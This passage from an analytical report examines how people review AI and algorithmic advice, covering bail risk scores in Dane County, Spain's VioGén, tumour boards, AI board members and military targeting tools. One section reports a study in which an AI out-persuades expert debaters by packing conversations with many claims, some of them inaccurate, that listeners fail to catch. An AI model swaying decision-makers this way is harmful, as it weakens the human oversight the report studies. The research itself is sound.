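The trials with planted errors also made the AI wrong in half of the cases, so the average drop in accuracy would be much smaller with a more reliable system. If flawed advice lowers the rate of correct first-choice diagnoses by 29 percentage points, as estimated above, an AI that errs in 5% of cases would lower it by about 1.4 points compared with one that never errs. This assumes that doctors would be as likely to catch rare errors as frequent ones. They might be less likely to, because a doctor who has seen fifty good recommendations has less reason to check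 the next one than a doctor who has just found two mistakes in six. A better model's errors may also be harder to spot.

The heart-sound study is similarly hard to generalise from. An AI's fall from 90% reliability to zero within one experiment should be easier to notice than a slow decline or failures limited to an unusual group of patients. If physicians miss the abrupt failure, they may well miss the gradual one. But in practice, unlike in the experiment, they have months to become suspicious, they learn how some patients fared, and they hear from colleagues who have had the same trouble.

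*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. To check whether physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who did not, and did barely better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

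The researchers interpret this as strong evidence that physicians were not directly adopting the AI's output. It does count against wholesale copying, since that would probably have left some trace in the notes. But the trial can't show that the physicians would have caught a serious error, because their notes could look the same whether they had checked the chatbot's assessments carefully or hardly read them.

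## A judge and police officers with a risk score

A judge who sets bail that a defendant can't pay never learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released. Similarly, a police officer who arranges protection for a woman never learns whether her former partner would have attacked her without it. A doctor who misses a diagnosis, by contrast, may find out when the patient comes back. Judges and police officers also decide without a team like Colorado's, where one doubtful colleague can delay a decision. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what a risk score adds to a judge's decisions. The evidence is much thinner for Spain, where police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of repeated partner violence.

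### Bail hearings in Dane County

Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a first appearance hearing to decide how the arrested person will await trial. In Dane County, the main choice is between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail (a deposit the person must pay before release). Some people pay the bail and go home, and some who sign a bond stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

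The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's criminal history and age, but not race or sex, to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of new criminal activity. It also flags a high risk of new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these results with local considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. The judge may follow, modify or ignore the recommendation.

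In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, which the formula did not use. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest.

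The lawyers could also see the printout, according to the trial's final summary by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Any effect of the score may therefore have come partly through the lawyers' arguments.

### How often the judge departed from the advice

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial. They compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

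| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Advice was cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Advice was a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| All disagreements | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

The judge's override rate is 24.5%. According to the paper, the judge went against the recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure is not an override rate because it comes from cases in which the judge was not given the recommendations.

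The difference between the two columns, 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, is the effect of the advice on agreement. Most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway, because the judge and the formula use partly different facts and often reach different answers. The judge chose a signature bond for 705 people in each half of the trial. As in Colorado, the score changed some individual decisions but left the overall rate about the same.

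The override rate shows that the judge was not rubber-stamping the advice, but it can't show whether the overrides were any good.

### Finding errors when half the outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate each decision by what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. A signature bond counts as an error if the person would have committed a new crime, and cash bail counts as an error, which we can call needless bail, if the person would not have.

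When the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, researchers can't simply count the judge's errors, but they can compare the two halves of the trial because assignment was random.

Everyone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond received either a signature bond (a safe release) or cash bail (needless bail). Because the case numbers made the two halves alike, these people should make up the same share of each half. If the score increases safe releases by one percentage point, it must therefore reduce needless bail by one point:

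change in needless bail = −(change in safe releases)

The court can observe safe releases, so the researchers can calculate the change in needless bail without knowing how much there was in either half. (The text of the version published in *PNAS* in 2025 leaves out the minus sign, but the theorem that follows it is correct.)

Counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data illustrate the calculation. With the score, 503 of 948 people (53.1%) received a signature bond and had no recorded new crime, compared with 494 of 943 (52.4%) without it. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two kinds of error fell by a little under two percentage points.

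That change is much too small to distinguish from chance, because the 95% margin of error in this simple calculation is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the characteristics of each case, find no statistically significant change in total errors or in either kind of error. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the simple calculation is still consistent with a moderate benefit or harm.

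The method depends on the score affecting people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That would not hold if, for example, a defence lawyer told a client about a high score and the client became more careful. This is possible because the lawyers have access to the printout, but the effect is probably small.

### The score without the judge

No one in the trial had bail set by the formula alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues can still put limits on how well the formula would have done, because it can only do better or worse than the judge in cases where the two disagree.

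The judge saw the advice and disagreed with it in 232 cases. In 162 of these, the judge granted a signature bond against advice to set cash bail, so the outcomes are on record. About 30% of everyone the judge released went on to commit a new crime. If the same rate held for these 162 people, 49 of them committed a new crime, and the judge would have been right to depart from the advice in 113 cases and wrong in 49.

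In the other 70 cases, the judge set cash bail against advice to grant a signature bond, and nobody knows whether these people would have committed a new crime with a signature bond. The judge was right in 113 of the 232 overrides if none of them would have, and in 183 if all of them would have. The formula alone would therefore have made between 6 fewer and 134 more errors than the judge.

This is the catch-rate test from the start of the report, under which people improve on the machine only if more than half of their overrides are right. In the example, the share of correct overrides is between 49% and 79%, so the judge probably passes, but the outcomes don't prove it. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by also using released people from the other half of the trial, since people with the same advice should be equally likely to offend in both halves.

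Their estimates show that the formula alone would have set substantially more needless bail than the judge. They found no clear difference in how many people each would have released who then committed a crime. Whether the judge was better overall depends on how bad each error is:

| Outcome the decision should prevent | Evidence favours the judge if needless bail counts as at least |
|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release |
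| New crime | 1.78 times as bad |
| New violent crime | 0.35 times as bad |

If the two errors count equally, the evidence on new crime is therefore inconclusive. The paper's abstract nevertheless says without qualification that replacing the judge would worsen the decisions. But no weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100, produced clear evidence in favour of the formula.

They also gave Llama 3, an open-source language model, the inputs to the assessment and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It would also have set needless bail more often than the judge. But Llama 3 was not given the police account of the arrest or the lawyers' information, and it is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

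The judge with the score did better than the score alone, at least in avoiding needless bail, but no better than the judge alone, so the combination fell short of complementarity. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, combining people and AI tended to produce gains when the people were better than the AI. The judge seems to have been better than the score here, but the trial found no gain from combining them.

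Advice might help more if the judge saw it only in selected cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for selecting them and found that the judge should see the recommendation only when the violence flag was raised and both other scores were fairly high. They estimated that this rule would lower the error rate by only one percentage point.

### Whether the judge corrected unequal advice

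A human reviewer might also protect people from advice that treats some groups more harshly, and the Dane County results give some support for this. If the formula had decided alone, it would have set needless bail for non-white people more often than the judge did, and its total error rate for them would have been significantly higher. For white people, the comparison of total errors was inconclusive.

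The judge's response to the advice may have widened a different disparity, the existing gap between men and women. Imai and colleagues found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, but stricter towards men with high scores. The formula doesn't use sex, so a man and a woman with identical records and ages would have the same scores, and any widening would have to come from how the judge used them. The evidence is only suggestive because just 400 of the 1,891 people were women. Imai and colleagues saw little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, and Griffin and colleagues later found no significant change in their measures of racial fairness.

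### Why changed decisions did not change outcomes

The final results cover all the cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In this larger sample, the score clearly moved decisions towards the advice. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, the share who received a signature bond fell from 58% without the score to 45% with it. The share who received bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, which accounts for most of that difference.

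But new criminal activity after the hearings hardly changed, occurring in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates or days people spent in jail before their cases ended.

They offer two explanations, which they describe as their best guesses. The first is that the score separates high-risk people from low-risk people poorly. Among those who spent at least one day out of jail, the share who missed a court date rose only modestly with the score. The selective labels problem may account for part of this, since people who stayed in jail throughout could not miss a date and are not in the comparison.

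The second explanation is that bail rarely changes behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way on either. If the advice changes about 6% of decisions, as in the early data, and does so equally often for both groups, it changes the decision for someone whose behaviour depends on bail in only about 3 cases in 1,000, which is too few for any trial of this size to detect.

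This also exposes a weakness that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge in their definition of an error. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime after paying. An earlier method by Imai and colleagues distinguishes people who would offend anyway from people whose misconduct the decision could prevent, but it needs stronger assumptions. The Colorado teams faced a similar problem, because a family's high risk did not guarantee that a visit would help.

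A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The summary of the final results came four years later.

### What one judge can tell us

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding cases with and without the score, so differences between judges can't explain the result. But the margins of error reflect only chance in which cases came up, not in which judge heard them. Another judge might follow the advice nearly always, or depart from it as often as this judge did but in the wrong cases.

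After seeing hundreds of printouts, the judge may also have learned to guess which records produce high scores and used that knowledge in cases without a printout. That would make decisions in the two halves of the trial more alike and shrink the measured effect of the score. The researchers limited this risk by using only each person's first case, and they report evidence consistent with no such carry-over. Griffin and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", so more than one official may have taken part in the full trial, but their summary gives only pooled results.

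### How Spanish police use VioGén

VioGén helps police decide how much protection to give someone who reports violence by a partner or former partner. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) describes the procedure. After making inquiries, an officer enters the evidence in a form, and the system returns one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" (0) to "extreme" (4). The officer in charge then decides on preventive measures, from periodic reports on the case to preventive imprisonment of the aggressor. The system had 63,656 active cases at the end of 2020, up from 52,635 four years earlier.

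In the version that paper analysed, the level estimated the risk of further violence of any severity, not specifically the risk of a killing. A woman whose partner was likely to shove her again could therefore have a higher level than one whose partner was less likely to attack her but more likely to kill her. An officer who took "low risk" to mean "unlikely to be killed" would misread the level even if the system had calculated it correctly.

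Much of the information comes from the victim's answers to a questionnaire. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) warns that ambiguous questions, and when police ask them, could make the predictions inaccurate or biased. A woman who has just reported an assault may be too frightened to describe earlier attacks, or may not realize that a question covers threats as well as physical violence.

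The officer is well placed to notice this if he has spoken to her. He may have seen her hesitate or contradict herself, which a tick in a box does not record. But the same officer may both enter the answers and review the result. If he misunderstood her when he filled in the form, his impression of the case and the computed level will contain the same mistake, and he will see no conflict between them.

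The police let officers raise risk levels in case they are too low. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* reports, citing earlier work, that officers in most cases trusted VioGén's scoring despite warning signs. It calls this automation bias and considers the system likely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

### What an unchanged risk level can mean

Officers who leave nearly every risk level unchanged may be approving the levels without checking them, or the levels may nearly always be right. Suppose VioGén gives 1,000 women a level too low for protection, and 20 of them are in real danger. Each of three police units raises the level for 50 of the 1,000 women and leaves the other 95% unchanged.

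| Unit | Women in danger whose level it raises | Levels it raises needlessly | Women in danger it leaves unprotected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each case well | 18 | 32 | 2 | 90% |
| Picks cases at random | 1 | 49 | 19 | 5% |
| Responds to the wrong signs | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0% |

A perfect officer would raise just 20 levels and leave 98% unchanged, which would look even more passive than these invented units.

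Even the best of the three units makes more mistakes than the system would have made alone. It corrects 18 errors and introduces 32, so it fails the catch-rate test if all errors count equally. It passes if leaving a woman in danger is at least 1.8 times as bad as protecting someone who didn't need it, and most people would put the ratio far higher. Letting officers raise a risk level to protect more women makes sense on that view, but needless protection takes up officers' time, which another woman may need.

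The report that officers ignored warning signs is more informative than how often they left the risk level unchanged, because it concerns errors they could have caught. The strength of this evidence depends on how investigators found the cases. If they started with women who were later attacked, the signs would be easier to recognise in hindsight, and many women with the same signs may have come to no harm. A fair test would follow every woman with those signs, recording whether officers raised her risk level and what happened to her.

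Even then, it would be hard to tell whether some risk levels were right. If an officer raises a level and no attack follows, the protection may have worked or the woman may never have been in danger. Some victims will not report a further assault, so a file with no new reports doesn't prove that a low level was right.

The method from Dane County could help with the first of these problems. Police would hide the computed level from officers in a random half of new cases, and officers would decide on protection in every case. Researchers could then compare the two halves for later attacks on women who received no protection. This would show whether seeing the level helped officers choose whom to protect, though it would need a great many cases because serious attacks are rare. To find out how often officers catch the system's errors, police would also have to record each officer's own assessment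 before the officer sees the level.

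## Tumour boards and company boards with an AI participant

The judge in Dane County could act on what a lawyer had said without repeating it to anyone. In a committee, a fact that only one member knows can affect the decision only if she mentions it and the others take it seriously. A committee has more knowledge to draw on than a single reviewer, but it can fail to use that knowledge. The Colorado trial did not settle whether bigger teams make better use of what their members know.

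### Facts that only one member has

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. The facts every member has support a plausible but inferior option, and the best option becomes clear only when members pool the facts they hold separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus started this research in 1985. As *Consilience* (2026) summarises it, groups are more likely to mention and repeat facts that several members have than facts that only one has. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were much less likely to reach the right answer in a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts.

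Suppose a committee of three has to choose between options A and B. A has four advantages, all in papers that everyone has read. B has six, but each member knows only two, with no overlap between members. Each member therefore counts four points for A and two for B. If they pooled what they knew, B would win six to four.

Suppose that each member mentions 40% of the facts she knows, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the three mentions a particular advantage of A is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The chance for an advantage of B is only 40%, because only one member knows it. After the discussion, the average member knows all four advantages of A and 3.6 advantages of B, so she still prefers A. For her to know as many advantages of B as of A, members would have to mention half of the facts that they alone know.

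Nobody in this example is biased or careless. Real groups have the added difficulty that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer and discount facts against it.

### What the AI has read

Whether an AI would help this committee depends on which facts it receives. If it has all ten, it can recommend B and list the six reasons. Each member can confirm two of them from her own knowledge, which gives her some basis for trusting the others. But an AI that reads the whole file still has only what somebody wrote down. If the members never recorded B's advantages, the AI will recommend A based on the four facts that everyone already has.

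That recommendation contains no new evidence, but members may treat it as a fourth opinion. Suppose each member counts it as two extra points for A. A then has six points, so even if the discussion brings out all six of B's advantages, the result is a tie rather than a win for B.

This is the same double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models it with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If she wrongly treats the AI's evidence as independent of hers, she still benefits from it when the overlap is low, but at intermediate levels a weak AI makes her decisions worse. In a related model, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. These are mathematical results about one person and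 one AI, whereas in a committee the members' information also overlaps with each other's.

An experiment with individuals suggests that seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to make less use of what only they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire. Participants saw ratings for education and experience, and in the second half of the task they also saw a rating for personality fit. The researchers told them that the AI never received the personality rating. Participants made a first decision alone and a final one after seeing the AI's recommendation.

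The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2% when participants saw only the recommendation, but by 15.0% when they also saw the AI's full reasoning. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of these cases without the reasoning and 81.7% with it. A shortened version had a similar effect. The loss is small, but it occurred even though participants knew what the AI lacked and had already committed to an answer. The Colorado workers also knew what their score left out, but they saw no reasoning with it.

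### Groups with an AI facilitator

The group experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested a more modest use of AI, in which a language model managed the discussion but had none of the facts.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Counting one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad one, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 on the full set of facts. But in each member's own briefing, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. Groups had either no help, a one-line reminder to share information, a human facilitator without special training, or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

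With GPT-4o's help, groups brought up about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did. GPT-4o often addressed quiet members by name, and all five members contributed a new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But only 23% of its groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the transcripts, members of 63% of the groups with GPT-4o mentioned enough facts to put Eldoron ahead. So at least 40% of these groups had enough information to favour Eldoron but chose another city. Choices were also more closely related to the facts about Myloria than to the facts about Eldoron. Failure to share information was only part of the problem, because groups that had the information still favoured the city their members had started with.

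*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result. Groups of three chose one of three candidates for a faculty job. GPT-5 followed the chat and rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It posted a message only if at least one rating was above 70 out of 100.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
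|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city for everyone | A different candidate for each member |
| When the AI posted | Every 90 seconds and on request | When it rated a message as useful enough |
| What counted as success | A majority chose the best city | All three chose the best candidate |
| Success without help | 31% | 33% |
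| Success with the AI | 23% | 57% |

The newer model and better timing may explain some of the contrast, but the tasks also differed. Members of Córdova's groups began with facts that pointed to different candidates, so they had a reason to ask each other questions. Alsobay's groups could agree on the wrong city immediately. A committee whose members have all read the same misleading summary is in the same position as Alsobay's groups, where the AI made no measurable difference to the decision.

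Córdova's measure of success also combines accuracy with agreement. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from persuading a third member to join two who were already right. Committees that decide by majority would benefit less from such persuasion.

In half of the AI-assisted groups, the AI messaged each member privately, while in the others everyone saw the same messages. Each arrangement succeeded in 26 of 46 groups, but participants preferred the shared one. One objected that the AI "had different responses for every group member". A board whose directors each consult their own assistant may face the same objection, because directors cannot question advice that only a colleague has seen.

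Replacing the people with several AI agents wouldn't remove the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduces 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models, built after groups of models had consistently failed at earlier ones.

Córdova's facilitator could do three things, one of which was to play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative, so the trial can't show how much that role contributed. Chiang and Ming Yin, another of the researchers, had published a paper on such a devil's advocate in 2024. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes work in which a language model argued either against an AI's recommendation or against the majority of a group. If the AI and the majority both prefer A because of the same common facts, opposing either one may bring out the case for B. But if the AI has read everything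 and correctly recommends B, arguing against it will help the group stick with the wrong choice.

### Tumour boards

At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists discuss one cancer patient and agree on a treatment recommendation. They all see the same scans, laboratory results and case summary. Members may also know things the others don't. The surgeon may have examined the patient, for instance, and the oncologist may know which side effects the patient would not accept.

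In the 2010s, IBM sold Watson for Oncology, software that recommended cancer treatments. Hospitals often tested it by counting the cases in which it agreed with their tumour boards. Most of the recent studies of language models still use this measure, called concordance.

Agreement between an AI and a tumour board is hard to interpret. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas, found that several models agreed with the board in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. But the board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that recommended chemotherapy for everybody would have matched the type of treatment 72% of the time. The researchers also point out that a board's recommendation isn't necessarily the only correct answer, because it reflects local practice and details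 about the patient that a written summary may omit.

Agreement also tends to be highest in the cases where a board needs the least help. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the model's recommendations fully matched German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases and had major deviations in five. The full matches included all ten of the earliest-stage cases but only 11 of the other 20.

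Results also depend on the system. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* compared two widely used models and found that one model's recommendations agreed substantially with the board's, while the other's were more cautious and agreed less. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, recommendations from Gemini 2.5 with access to treatment guidelines matched the board's more often than those from MedGemma, a medical model without that access. Because the two systems differed in several ways, the comparison can't show how much the guidelines helped.

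A concordance rate doesn't show whether the AI would improve the board's decisions. That depends on how the board responds when the AI disagrees with it. Suppose concordance before the discussion is 65%, and in the 35 of 100 cases where they disagree, the board is right in 25 and the AI in 10. If the board sees the AI's advice and switches in 8 of the 10 cases where the AI is right and 5 of the 25 where the AI is wrong, it gains three correct decisions. If it switches in 4 of the 10 and 8 of the 25, it loses four.

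*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* goes further by showing AI advice to a real board. The board discussed 17 patients and made its decisions as usual, then saw recommendations from two small language models running on local computers and could revise them. In one case, the advice led to a substantial improvement by drawing attention to a follow-up examination that nobody had yet done.

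One case in 17 is 6% (95% confidence interval 0% to 29%), so such improvements could be very rare or fairly common. The board judged what counted as an improvement, and the study reports no effect on patient outcomes. The example is still useful because members could check the file and see that the examination was missing, without having to decide whether to trust the model's judgement over their own. Treatment recommendations are harder to settle this way, and the models' choice of first-line therapy matched the board's in only 35% and 41% of cases.

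Because the specialists decided first, the AI could not steer them towards the common facts before anyone had mentioned the other facts. But once a group has agreed, its members may be reluctant to reopen the case. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice earlier, so it can't show whether the board would then have used more of it.

### An observer and a member on company boards

Company boards have gone further than tumour boards in giving AI a formal role, but there is much less evidence about what it does there.

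In February 2024, the Abu Dhabi investment company IHC announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer. Its tasks include analysing data, assessing risks and monitoring compliance. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the minutes record its contributions. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, had earlier used an algorithm called VITAL. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes both systems as non-voting members without the legal duties of a director.

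*First in the Region* (2025), an announcement by Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced SKAI as an independent digital board member "with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and has access to the board's decisions going back to 2008. Euronews (2025) reported that it would be able to vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

Other documents make SKAI's status less clear. A draft listing document published by HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". The fund's web page, *Board of Directors*, lists eight members including SKAI, but the four it labels independent directors are all human. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only a natural person to be a director. He also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes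 in writing, since directors may not delegate their duties. The fund has replied that a separate law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this law covers who chooses the directors, not who is eligible to be one.

Even if SKAI's vote were valid, it would rarely decide the outcome. If all eight members vote and a simple majority wins, SKAI's vote can change the result only when the seven humans split four to three. SKAI and Aiden Insight would both have more influence by changing how the directors vote, which they can do without a vote of their own.

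The public record shows little about whether this happens. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes the first meeting SKAI attended. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that they would exceed the plan for the year. The account mentions no vote by SKAI and no director who questioned its figures. It also gives the previous year's total as 414 contracts with 516 producers. One of these numbers is probably wrong, since there are fewer contracts than producers, but it is unclear whether the error came from SKAI or from the official who wrote the account.

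Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* adds that SKAI has taken part in six board meetings, but the report does not cover how SKAI voted or whether it changed a decision. IHC (2025) claims that Aiden Insight has "significantly enhanced" its board's decision-making, but the source is a press release from IHC, which appointed Aiden Insight. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* reports that a new version of Aiden Insight attended the meeting on the results for the first quarter of 2025, after the quarter's 41% rise in revenue had already happened.

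A board could collect better evidence if members recorded a provisional vote on every item and then saw the AI's advice on a random half. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025, so each half would have about 40. If directors changed their minds on about a quarter of items, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be nearly 20 percentage points. Several similar boards would have to pool their records to learn much, and they would still need to agree on which decisions had turned out well.

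Some boards use AI less conspicuously. INSEAD Knowledge describes a Dutch chair who asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to re-examine four of her board's conclusions. It confirmed three and disagreed with the fourth, which the board then debated in more depth. As at the tumour board, the people had decided first, and the disagreement gave them a specific question to discuss.

### When the adviser argues better than the members

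Denying an AI a vote limits its influence only if the voters can resist a bad argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

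The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they narrowed the gap but did not close it.

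When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its advantage and did no better or worse than the coached debaters. Its messages were then about 55 words long instead of 294, and it made around 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their judgments of whether a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

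These participants were online volunteers, not directors or doctors, and they discussed public policy with a stranger. The AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the topic. The humans and the AI also spoke to different people, so the study didn't test what happens when a sceptical colleague answers the AI in front of the same audience. Among participants who responded to a survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a board that votes the same morning would decide before the effect had that long to fade.

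Persuasive advice is a danger for a committee because it makes members less likely to override the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30% of cases, and the committee catches half of its errors and rejects 5% of its correct advice. Joint accuracy is 81.5%, compared with 70% for the AI alone. If more persuasive arguments from the AI halve both rates, joint accuracy falls to 75.8%. Halving both rates always moves the result closer to what the AI would have achieved alone. That helps if the committee's overrides do more harm than good, but otherwise it reduces the benefit of having a committee.

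The members would still have final authority in that room, and they might feel well informed, but they would not have time to test what they hear. Checking 37 claims at one minute each would take 37 minutes. A member who knows a relevant fact that isn't in the papers would also have to get the others to notice it among all the claims in the papers.

One simple precaution the experiment suggests is to limit how much the AI may write and how fast. Even under those limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and brevity doesn't make its advice more accurate. A chair could also ask members to write down their provisional votes, and any facts they think only they have, before the AI contributes. Neither Hackenburg's team nor the group experiments tested these rules on a committee with an AI adviser, so we can only guess how much they would help.

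Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI may give power to whoever decides which positions it argues for. On a company board, that could be the staff who choose the AI's documents and write its instructions. Ospanov notes that people have to upload SKAI's materials and configure how it participates. Those people could influence every director at the meeting without sitting on the board or appearing in the minutes.

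## Military operations rooms

Staff in a military operations room follow events on shared displays and direct forces. Officers there may have to decide before a missile lands, whereas a company board can adjourn if its directors want more time to check an AI's figures. The officers' mistakes can also kill people. Armies keep most of the records secret, so the public evidence comes mainly from US Air Force experiments, surveys in which soldiers and civilians judged invented scenarios, and disputed accounts of how Israel chose targets in Gaza.

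### From a sensor to a commander's approval

The US Air Force breaks an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In May 2026, it tested a chain of AI tools that covered several of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. The first tool sorted incoming information into possible objects of interest. The second matched each object with available aircraft, weapons or other capabilities, and the third generated several plans. One captain said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, but finished five or six in that time with the tools.

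In a real operation, a military lawyer usually advises on a planned strike before a commander approves it. The table shows a typical decision from start to finish.

| Stage | What people see | What they can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and intelligence | Images, radar tracks, intercepted messages | The original material, its age and its source |
| Common display | A labelled symbol on a map | The original material, if the display links to it and somebody opens it |
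| Generated options | A ranked list of weapons or plans, sometimes with reasons | Whether a plan suits the weather, the fuel and the commander's aims |
| Legal review | A target file and a proposed plan | Whether the strike would be lawful if the file is right |
| Commander's approval | A few options | Whether any of them makes sense in the wider situation |

People at each stage receive the previous stage's conclusion, usually with less of the evidence for it. Suppose the first tool labels a water truck as a missile launcher. An analyst who opens the original image may notice the mistake. A planner sees a launcher on the map and asks which aircraft could reach it. The lawyer weighs the expected harm to civilians against the advantage of destroying a launcher, which would be sound reasoning if the launcher existed. By the time the commander decides, several colleagues have approved the strike,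 but most of them relied on the same label.

Errors also build up along the chain. If three tools are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of cases. An officer who sees only the final list may catch a bad plan, but would find little in it to reveal a mistake by the first tool.

The commander may still know something that no display shows, such as a ceasefire that diplomats are about to announce, and that is a good reason to reject every option. But other people, and increasingly software, choose which options the commander sees. Battle managers are the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a mission. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind these experiments, told DefenseScoop that they have to "package the options for the general". He wants computers to do that work.

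### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025, the Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job, and battle managers try it in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

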